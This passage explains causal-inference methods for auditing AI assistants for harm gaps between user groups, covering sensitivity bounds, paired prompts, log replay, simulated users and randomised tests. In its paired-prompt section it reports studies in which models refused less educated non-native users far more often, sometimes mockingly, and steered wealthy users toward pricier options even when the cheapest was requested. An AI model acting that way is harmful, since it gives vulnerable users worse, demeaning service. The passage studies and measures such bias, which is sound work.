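Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, avoid this problem by working from the bias itself. They compare the estimate the auditor has with the one the auditor would get by also adjusting for U, and prove that the difference has the size

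bias = |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S.

For an average gap, the terms are:

- C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in harm that U explains.
- C_D² is the proportional increase in the average of 1/[e(1 − e)] when the propensity score also uses U. It measures how much better U predicts the user's group.
- ρ is the correlation between the errors that omitting U causes in the harm model and in the propensity weights.
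- S is a scale that the auditor can estimate from the log.

For case complexity, C_Y² is 0.033, C_D² is 0.493, ρ is 0.753 and S is 0.827, which gives the 8-point bias. An auditor who knew nothing about ρ would set it to 1 and allow for a bias of up to 10.6 points.

The robustness value summarises this in one number. In the benefits example it is 9.2%, so a confounder that explains less than 9.2% of the remaining variation in both harm and group membership cannot remove the gap. (For group membership, the share is C_D² / (1 + C_D²).) Case complexity explains only 3.3% of the variation in harm, but it explains 33% of the variation in group membership, and together these are enough to remove the gap. An auditor should therefore check combinations of the two strengths as well as the robustness value.

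The strength of a confounder also depends on what the auditor is estimating. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated example from Booking.com to explain the method for effects on the treated, which here means the gap for group 1's mix of questions. For this estimate, C_D² is the proportional increase in the average odds, and its value for case complexity is 0.93 instead of 0.49.

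Auditors who find Λ easier to think about can use a formula from Chernozhukov and colleagues to convert it to the largest C_D² it allows. In the benefits example, a Λ of 3 allows a C_D² of up to 0.49, the same value as for case complexity. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend the bounds based on Λ to anyone who believes in a worst-case limit, and the conversion as a rough guide for everyone else.

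### Rankings under hidden confounding

Bounds can also show which parts of a ranking to trust. Suppose each group asks half of the medication questions, and the harm rates are 6% in one group and 2% in the other. The table gives the range of possible gaps, in percentage points, if the same Λ applies everywhere.

| Λ | Benefits | Medication | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 5.3 to 10.6 | 3.3 to 4.8 | −0.7 to 0.8 |
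| 1.5 | 1.8 to 13.8 | 2.5 to 5.8 | −1.5 to 1.8 |
| 2 | −3.4 to 18.2 | 1.5 to 7.5 | −2.6 to 3.4 |

The auditor can rank one context above another only if their ranges do not overlap. Benefits ranks above medication up to a Λ of about 1.23 and above recipes up to 1.5. At Λ = 2, medication is the only context that certainly has a gap, although its estimated gap is half as large as that for benefits. An auditor might therefore prefer to publish the medication gap but would still want to investigate benefits.

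Zhang, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting and Ranking Individualized Treatment Rules with Unmeasured Confounding*, describe the result as a partial order, in which only some pairs can be ranked. They rank rules for deciding whom to treat, and warn against comparing two separate ranges when the same hidden confounder affects both. For example, English benefits questions are part of all benefits questions, so the auditor should calculate a range for the difference between their gaps. Comparing the separate ranges is enough for contexts with no conversations in common, such as benefits and medication, because Λ limits the confounding in each one separately.

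Searching for subgroups can produce more robust findings. In the Nigerian malaria programme discussed by Zhang and colleagues, the benefit found in 447 matched pairs of young children was far less sensitive to hidden confounding than the average benefit across all 1,560 pairs.

Using one Λ for every context is an assumption. If complexity matters for benefits but hardly matters for medication, the auditor might allow a Λ of 3 for benefits and 1.2 for medication. The benefits gap could then be anywhere from −12.8 to 25.6 points, and the medication gap anywhere from 3.3 to 4.8 points. *Precrop Payoffs* proves that equal bias preserves a ranking, but confounding of equal strength can bias the contexts by different amounts. At Λ = 1.5, it could account for up to 6.2 points of the benefits gap but only 1.5 points of the medication gap.

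The best evidence on whether subgroup rankings stay correct in practice comes from Microsoft. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a Windows feature that the company switched on at random for some devices, while other users could turn it on themselves. They could therefore compare estimates based on users' own choices with the experimental results. For the performance measure that the feature was meant to change, the estimates based on users' choices were wrong in every subgroup but ranked the subgroups correctly.

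| Subgroup | Experiment | Users' own choices | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect | −46 points | −56 points | −10 points |
| Smallest effect | −23 | −41 | −19 |

The bias was almost twice as large in the subgroup with the smallest effect, although Young and Dillon describe it as the same in all subgroups. The subgroups stayed in the correct order because their true effects were far apart. Contexts in a harm audit may differ by only a few points, and biases this unequal could easily reverse their order.

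Frazier and colleagues found that assuming a hidden confounder has the same strength for several outcomes can lead to a wrong estimate of how sensitive a conclusion is to it. An auditor who ranks contexts by both wrong answers and refusals may therefore need a separate limit on the confounder's strength for each.

### Comparing a hidden confounder with measured ones

An auditor can start judging what strength is plausible from knowledge of how the confounding might work. Chernozhukov and colleagues did this for the effect of eligibility for a workplace pension plan on household assets. Their main worry was that firms offering such plans might also contribute more to their employees' savings. Employers often matched contributions of up to 5% of salary, so the researchers calculated how much variation in assets three years of such contributions could explain. In one of their models, this gave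 a possible bias of about $4,200 in an estimate of about $9,000, so the effect would still be positive. When they calculated bounds for four income groups, the range for the second-lowest group extended slightly below zero.

If no such figures exist, the auditor can leave a measured variable out of the analysis and calculate its strength as if it were hidden, then use that as a benchmark. In the benefits and recipes log, leaving out the kind of question gives a Λ of 70% / 30% = 2.33. A hidden variable that strong could explain the benefits gap, which holds only up to a Λ of 1.67, but not the medication gap, which holds up to 3.

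This comparison is informative only if the hidden variable resembles the measured one. Case complexity has a Λ of 3, so it is stronger than the benchmark, but an auditor could not learn that from the log. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) notes that a benchmark does not limit the actual confounder without a strong assumption that the two are interchangeable. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) likewise warns against using benchmarks to rule out confounding. Benchmarks are most useful when the auditor already knows what kinds of variable matter. For example, an adviser who handles benefits claims might know whether complexity varies between the groups more than the kind of question does.

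Young and Dillon's study shows how badly a benchmark can fail. The measured variables predicted almost nothing about the targeted performance measure, so they used the strongest confounder of a different measure as the benchmark. A hidden confounder that strong would have moved their estimate of the effect by about one percentage point, from −53 to −52, but the experimental result was −43. The estimate also had a robustness value of about 75%, because the effect was so large that only an extreme confounder could have reduced it to zero. The estimate for the other performance measure matched the experiment, even though its robustness value was only 1.3%. Since the first estimate had the right direction but the wrong size despite its high robustness value, an auditor who needs the size of a gap should calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to cut it by, say, half, as well as to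 remove it.

*Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) found that leaving out a measured variable can suggest confounding even when no hidden confounder exists, which would tend to make the bounds too wide. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) builds the comparison into the model by limiting hidden confounding to a chosen multiple of the measured confounding. An auditor could then report, for example, that a gap would remain even with hidden confounding half as strong as the measured confounding. This claim is easier to understand, but it still depends on which variables the log contains.

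Data from before the treatment offer another benchmark. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) suggests assuming that confounding after the treatment is no stronger than the confounding visible before it. In the earlier example of names added to profiles in June, that limit would be the 3-point gap in May. This limit is too low because May's questions were easier.

### Using a small randomised sample

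A randomised sample can show that the confounding has at least a certain strength. De Bartolomeis and colleagues calculate bounds from the log for a range of values of Λ, average them over the contexts in the randomised sample, and find the smallest Λ at which the bounds are compatible with the randomised result.

Suppose the treatment is a name in the user's profile, and the auditor sends the assistant benefits questions with names assigned at random. With about 2,800 questions for each group of names, the auditor might find a gap of zero, with a 95% interval from −2 to 2 points. The log's lower bound falls to 2 points, the top of that interval, at Λ = 1.48. If the log is large enough to ignore sampling error, the true Λ must be at least 1.48. This is well below the true value of 3 because the test detects only the confounding needed to explain the difference between the two results.

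The method assumes that the effect in each context is the same in the randomised sample as in the log, and that every context in the sample also occurs in the log. It would not work for a treatment the auditor cannot assign, such as ethnicity itself. De Bartolomeis and colleagues argue that it still has an advantage over benchmarks from measured variables, because no theorem connects the strength of those variables to the strength of the hidden confounder. If the benefits sample implies a Λ of at least 1.48, the auditor should doubt any other gap that disappears at a smaller Λ, unless there is reason to think the confounding is weaker for that gap.

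## Collecting data that removes the confounding

A sensitivity analysis shows how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result, but an auditor can sometimes remove the confounder by collecting new data. The auditor can send an AI system the same request many times and choose which signal of the user's group to include with each one.

### Paired prompts

In a paired-prompt audit, the auditor sends the same request twice and changes only the signal. The police dispatch study and OpenAI's test of user names both worked this way.

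Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short description of the user before each of 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. The descriptions varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native English speakers than when the prompt had no description. On the science questions, Claude had the clearest drops in accuracy, and GPT-4's drops were not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for users described as both less educated and non-native speakers.

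Claude refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a user description. The other two models refused these users no more often than usual. About 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language, compared with less than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users.

The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, but the models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently. The descriptions also changed several things at once, and the gap may partly reflect where the user lived, since one refusal mentioned life in the user's "small village". A language model wrote many of the descriptions, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these may be caricatures. But adding a description does not by itself explain the losses, because Claude was more accurate than usual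 for some highly educated users.

Two larger audits followed in autumn 2026. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models access to fictional users' profiles or emails and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance and PhD programmes. The 32 users covered every combination of five attributes: wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. All were called Alex, made the same requests and had the same 200 options. In 325,000 trials, eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain with enough valid data. The table gives the gap between wealthy and poor users for three of these models.

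| Model | Flights | Flights, user asks for the cheapest | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $20 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $208 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $21 | $191 |

Recommending an expensive flight isn't always a harm, since wealthy travellers may prefer comfort, but it is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest one. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, although one option cost $91. A numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

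Because the five attributes varied independently, the researchers could also find out which one mattered. Hiding the users' finances removed most of the gap, but hiding their jobs did not, and it raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. A developer who hides one attribute should therefore measure the gap again, because the model may rely more on the others.

The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product. The same objection applies to any audit that tests a model through a developer interface, without the product's own instructions and safeguards.

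*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to fictional Indians who wanted financial advice. With each answer, GPT-4o estimated the person's wealth, income and savings before and after following the advice. The table gives the totals in thousands of rupees for men and women who were otherwise identical.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
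|---|---|---|---|
| Mean before advice | 165.4 | 264.7 | 60.1% |
| Mean after advice | 263.6 | 386.9 | 46.8% |
| Median before advice | 25 | 27 | 8.0% |
| Median after advice | 100 | 120 | 20.0% |

The means are much further apart than the medians because of some very large estimates for older people. The gap before the advice also reflects only GPT-4o's guess about who the user is. The gain from the advice, which is closer to a measure of harm, averaged 122,200 rupees for men and 98,200 for women, making it 24% higher for men. Estimated totals after the advice were also about 113,000 rupees lower for members of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (India's official categories for some historically disadvantaged groups) than for people in the General category.

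When the prompt also named the user's district, the mean gender gap after advice was only 7.9%. Mahajan concludes that geography strongly affects the model's assumptions. But age may explain some of the difference, because the users with a district all appear to have been 25, while the others were aged 18 to 70, and the estimates were largest and most variable at 70. The median gap fell only from 20% to 15.4%. Pairing makes the comparison between men and women fair, but it doesn't make two contexts comparable, so an auditor who finds a larger gap in one context can't conclude that the context caused it.

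Dialect is harder to vary than a label because it runs through the whole prompt. Harvey and colleagues took questions that Amazon had published as examples for its shopping assistant, Rufus, and rewrote them in five other English dialects with a rule-based tool built on linguists' records. They also made versions without capitals or punctuation and with typing errors, which brought the total to 720 prompts. Rufus gave worse answers in the less privileged dialects, especially when the prompt contained errors. For example, when asked in standard American English whether a jacket was machine washable, it answered correctly, but it replied to "this here jacket machine washable?" with links to other jackets.

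### Replaying logged prompts

The average gap in these audits depends on the researchers' choice of questions and users. To estimate the gap in real use, an auditor can replay prompts from a deployment log:

1. Draw a random sample of opening prompts, leaving out those that already reveal the user's group.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt to decide which group's signal to add, such as a name in the user's profile.
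3. Send the prompt to the same version of the system, with the same instructions.
4. Score the answer without showing the scorer the signal.

The propensity score is then 0.5 for every prompt, and no hidden variable can be related to the signal except by chance. In the earlier example of case complexity, 60% of benefits questions were complex. About 60% of the questions with each signal would now be complex, so both harm rates would be about 17.6% and the false gap of 8 points would disappear.

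A replay also solves the overlap problem. The log in the asylum example had 990 questions from group 1 and 10 from group 0, whereas a replay would send about 500 with each signal. With harm rates of 40% and 20%, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 14 to 26 points, instead of from −5 to 45.

The auditor can then grow a causal forest on the replayed prompts, with the signal as the treatment and a known propensity score. The auditor must still use honest estimation and correct for multiple tests, but hidden confounding of the signal can no longer create a false hot spot. No published study appears to have done this with a deployment log.

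The analysis is even simpler if the auditor sends every prompt with both signals. Each prompt then has an observed difference,

Dᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0),

which is 1 if only the answer with group 1's signal is harmful, −1 if only the other answer is, and 0 if the two agree. The average of D in a context is the gap there, so an ordinary regression forest that predicts D from the context is enough. This does not quite reveal the effect for a single prompt, because the system's answers are partly random, but the randomness averages out.

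Sending both versions of each prompt can also save money. Suppose 11% of benefits prompts get harmful answers in both versions, 9% only in group 1's version, and 1% only in group 0's. The harm rates are then 20% for group 1 and 12% for group 0, as before. The auditor would need about 115 prompts, or 230 answers, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If a coin toss decided which version of each prompt to send, the auditor would need about 650 answers.

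Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replay of this kind in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 Americans to write prompts seeking financial advice, kept the 83% that did not reveal the writer's gender, and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. They also replaced the financial details with those of simulated people, then sent the prompts to GPT-5.2. The table shows the effect on the recommended share of savings in diversified stock funds, in percentage points.

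| Comparison | Who wrote the prompt | Which label it carried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.96 | −0.54 | −1.50 |
| Black and white people | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Asian and white people | −0.65 | −0.16 | −0.81 |

About a third of the gender gap came from the label, with a standard error of 0.15 points, and the other two thirds came from differences in what men and women wrote. The race labels had no significant effect. Choukhmane and colleagues caution that developers may have trained models to ignore explicit statements such as "I am Black", so a name or a dialect could still have an effect.

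### What a replay misses

A replay measures the effect of only one of the many signals that real users send. If the assistant misreads group 1's dialect, a replay that changes only the profile name will show no gap. Rewriting the prompts in the dialect, as Harvey and colleagues did, would help, but a tool that does this may not reproduce how people write to a chatbot. Leaving out prompts that reveal the user's group is also risky, because the assistant may treat the groups most differently when the user's group is obvious.

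The two groups may also ask for different things. In the financial study, differences in what people wrote mattered more than the label. An auditor can partly allow for this by reporting the gap separately for each group's prompts, if the log records which group wrote each prompt.

Nobody acts on a replayed answer, so a replay cannot show whether a user loses a payment or asks an adviser. It also cannot continue the conversation, because the user's second message replied to the original answer.

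### Simulated users

Some researchers have a language model play the user so that the conversation can continue. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can bring confounding back.

Suppose a researcher tells a model to play a 30-year-old man and talk to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise technically and the other in general terms. The model may play a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second, because those are the people who usually have such conversations. If the man likes the second coach better, that may be because the model is now playing someone who is easier to please.

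In symbols, let A be the version of the assistant, L the traits in the instructions and U the traits left unstated. The average response is

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, U = u, L] × P(U = u | A = a, L),

where the sum runs over all values of u. In an experiment with real people, random assignment makes the second factor the same for both versions. With simulated users it can change with a, even though both started with the same instructions.

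Lin and colleagues tested for this by asking simulated users about traits that the conversation could not have changed, such as race and citizenship. They compared the answers under the two versions with

½ Σ | P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L) |,

where z runs over the possible answers. If 60% of simulated users claim to be citizens under one version and 50% under the other, the result is 0.1. These questions are negative controls, and the true difference is zero, though small samples give a positive value by chance.

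The test covered six models, using opinion surveys and conversations about books and films. Most models showed clear shifts. Adding details to the instructions often reduced the shift. In the surveys, answers to questions about the subject of the experiment reduced it, but general facts such as region, income and education increased it for several models. Added details hardly changed the shift in GPT-OSS-20B's conversations about books and films.

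An auditor who assigns the simulated user to a group would probably face the same problem. If the model playing the user invented complex benefits cases for 60% of users with one name and 50% of users with another, the false gap would be 1.6 points (0.1 × 16). The auditor should therefore write out the facts of each case and check afterwards that the simulated user kept to them. The problem could also have affected the earlier experiment that scored a chatbot for delusion-related language, because the simulated person may have changed along with the chatbot.

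### Using the system's own randomness

To learn how answers affect real people, the auditor needs variation in the answers that is unrelated to the people. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) point out in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that chatbots and recommendation systems already provide this variation. The same prompt could have produced a different answer, so each conversation is an experiment with one participant. Kireyev used the same randomness to study refusals, but had to estimate the chance of a refusal from each prompt's text.

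Athey, Imbens and Ji propose logging two more things for each conversation: an answer the user could have received but did not, and how likely it was relative to the answer the user saw. Let V be 1 if the answer the user saw has some feature, such as a warning to check with an adviser, and let V′ be the same for the unseen answer. If the two answers were equally likely to be the one shown, the effect of the feature is

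τ = E[Y | V = 1, V′ = 0] − E[Y | V = 0, V′ = 1].

The estimate uses only conversations in which exactly one of the two answers has the feature. Users on both sides of the comparison had the same kind of pair of answers, and chance decided which one they saw.

For example, suppose half of 2,000 benefits conversations concern complex cases, but the log does not record which ones. The assistant includes a warning in 80% of its answers to complex cases and 20% of its answers to simple ones. Without a warning, 40% of users with complex cases and 15% of those with simple cases lose a payment. A warning lowers both rates by 10 percentage points. A direct comparison would wrongly suggest that warnings increase losses, because 25% of the users who saw a warning lost a payment, compared with 20% of those who did not. The table shows what happens if the developer also logs a second, independent answer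 to every prompt.

| Case | Only the seen answer has a warning | Only the unseen answer has a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | 160 users, 30% lose a payment | 160 users, 40% lose a payment |
| Simple | 160 users, 5% lose a payment | 160 users, 15% lose a payment |
| All | 320 users, 17.5% | 320 users, 27.5% |

The difference is −10 points, which is the true effect. The auditor doesn't need a model of who gets warnings or any information about the cases. But 1,360 of the 2,000 conversations drop out because either both answers have a warning or neither does.

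Some systems first pick two candidates and then choose between them with unequal probabilities. If q is the probability of choosing the candidate with the feature, the estimate is the average of

V·Y / q − (1 − V)·Y / (1 − q)

over the pairs in which only one candidate has it. (The paper defines its probability as that of the item shown, but the formula is right only if q is the probability of the item with the feature.)

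Unequal weights are wrong when a chatbot simply produces two independent answers, because either order was equally likely, however rare one of the answers is. Athey, Imbens and Ji mistakenly apply them in this case too. In the example, weighting the 640 pairs by the 80% and 20% chances would give an effect of about −39 points.

Those weights do work if the auditor applies them to all 2,000 conversations. To estimate them using Athey, Imbens and Ji's method, the auditor replays the prompt until the kind of answer the user saw has appeared, say, five times, then divides the number of replays by five. For a complex case in which the user saw a warning, this takes 6.25 replays on average, so the average weight is 1.25, which is exactly 1/0.8.

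The method rests on three main assumptions:

- Given the possible answers, chance alone decides which one the user sees.
- The unseen answer comes from the same process as the seen one, with the same model version, instructions and settings.
- Answers with and without the feature both have a reasonable chance of appearing.

The auditor can test the second assumption. Among prompts whose replays contain a warning 80% of the time, about 80% of the answers that users saw should contain one too. Hidden routing could cause a mismatch.

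There are no field results yet. Athey, Imbens and Ji illustrate the method with a mathematical model in which a system chooses two loan appeals for each person and shows one at random. The more the system matched appeals to people's tastes, the further a simple regression's estimate was from the true effect. Adjusting for recorded tastes corrected this error, except when the system also responded to an unrecorded trait. The estimate based on the randomized pairs matched the true effect in both cases.

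The estimate includes the effects of everything that tends to come with the feature. If answers with warnings are also longer, the 10-point effect includes the effect of length. That may suit a developer who plans to tell the assistant to give more warnings, since the answers would probably get longer too.

### Differential impact from logged alternatives

This method measures an output's effect on users, so it can estimate differential impact. It cannot estimate a harm gap, because chance varies only the answer to a given prompt, not the user's group.

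The auditor could fit a causal forest to conversations in which only one of the two answers was wrong, and look for the contexts where the effect of a wrong answer on lost payments differs most between the groups. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the auditor would still need to find out who lost a payment.

Even then, Athey, Imbens and Ji show that groups can seem to respond differently only because the system offers them different pairs of answers. For instance, the wrong answers shown to group 1 might be off by £500, and those shown to group 0 by £20. The auditor should compare pairs with errors of similar size before concluding that group 1 is more vulnerable.

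### Randomised product tests

A developer can also run a randomized experiment on its users. Adding a warning to a random half of answers about benefits would show how much warnings help each group. Hiding the profile name from the assistant for a random half of users would show the name's effects in real use, including on later messages and lost payments, which no replay can measure.

| Method | What chance decides | What it can measure | Who can run it |
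|---|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | Nothing, or the order of the prompts | Effect of a signal on invented requests | Anyone with access to the system |
| Replay | The signal | Effect of a signal on real requests | Anyone who also has a log |
| Logged alternatives | Which answer the user sees | Effect of an answer on users | The developer, or a partner with its records |
| Product test | The feature the developer changes | Effect of that change on users | The developer |

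Outsiders mainly struggle to get access. Athey, Imbens and Ji note that large technology firms run thousands of experiments a year, but academic researchers rarely see the data. Generating a second answer to each prompt doubles the cost of using the model, but the developer can reduce that cost by generating the answers later, in batches and for only a sample of prompts. Old model versions usually remain available for a while, though developers retire some.

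A product test needs fewer conversations than an analysis of logged alternatives. In the warnings example, a test would need about 540 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point effect. With one logged alternative per prompt, the auditor would need about 1,700, because only 32% of the pairs are informative. A test can also change only one thing, such as adding a warning with fixed wording, whereas the system's own randomness changes many things at once.

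Whether an experiment is ethical depends on the treatment. A developer could reasonably test a warning that it expects to help, but should not give people wrong benefits advice to see which group suffers more. Hiding names or stored facts is a harder case, because some users may get worse answers without them. Replays put no user at risk, but reusing private prompts still requires permission.

Logged alternatives let researchers study the effects of wrong answers that the system would have given anyway. But if a developer checks its logs soon enough, it will find users who have received bad advice and can still avoid losing a payment. It should then warn them, even though the warning would spoil the measurement.
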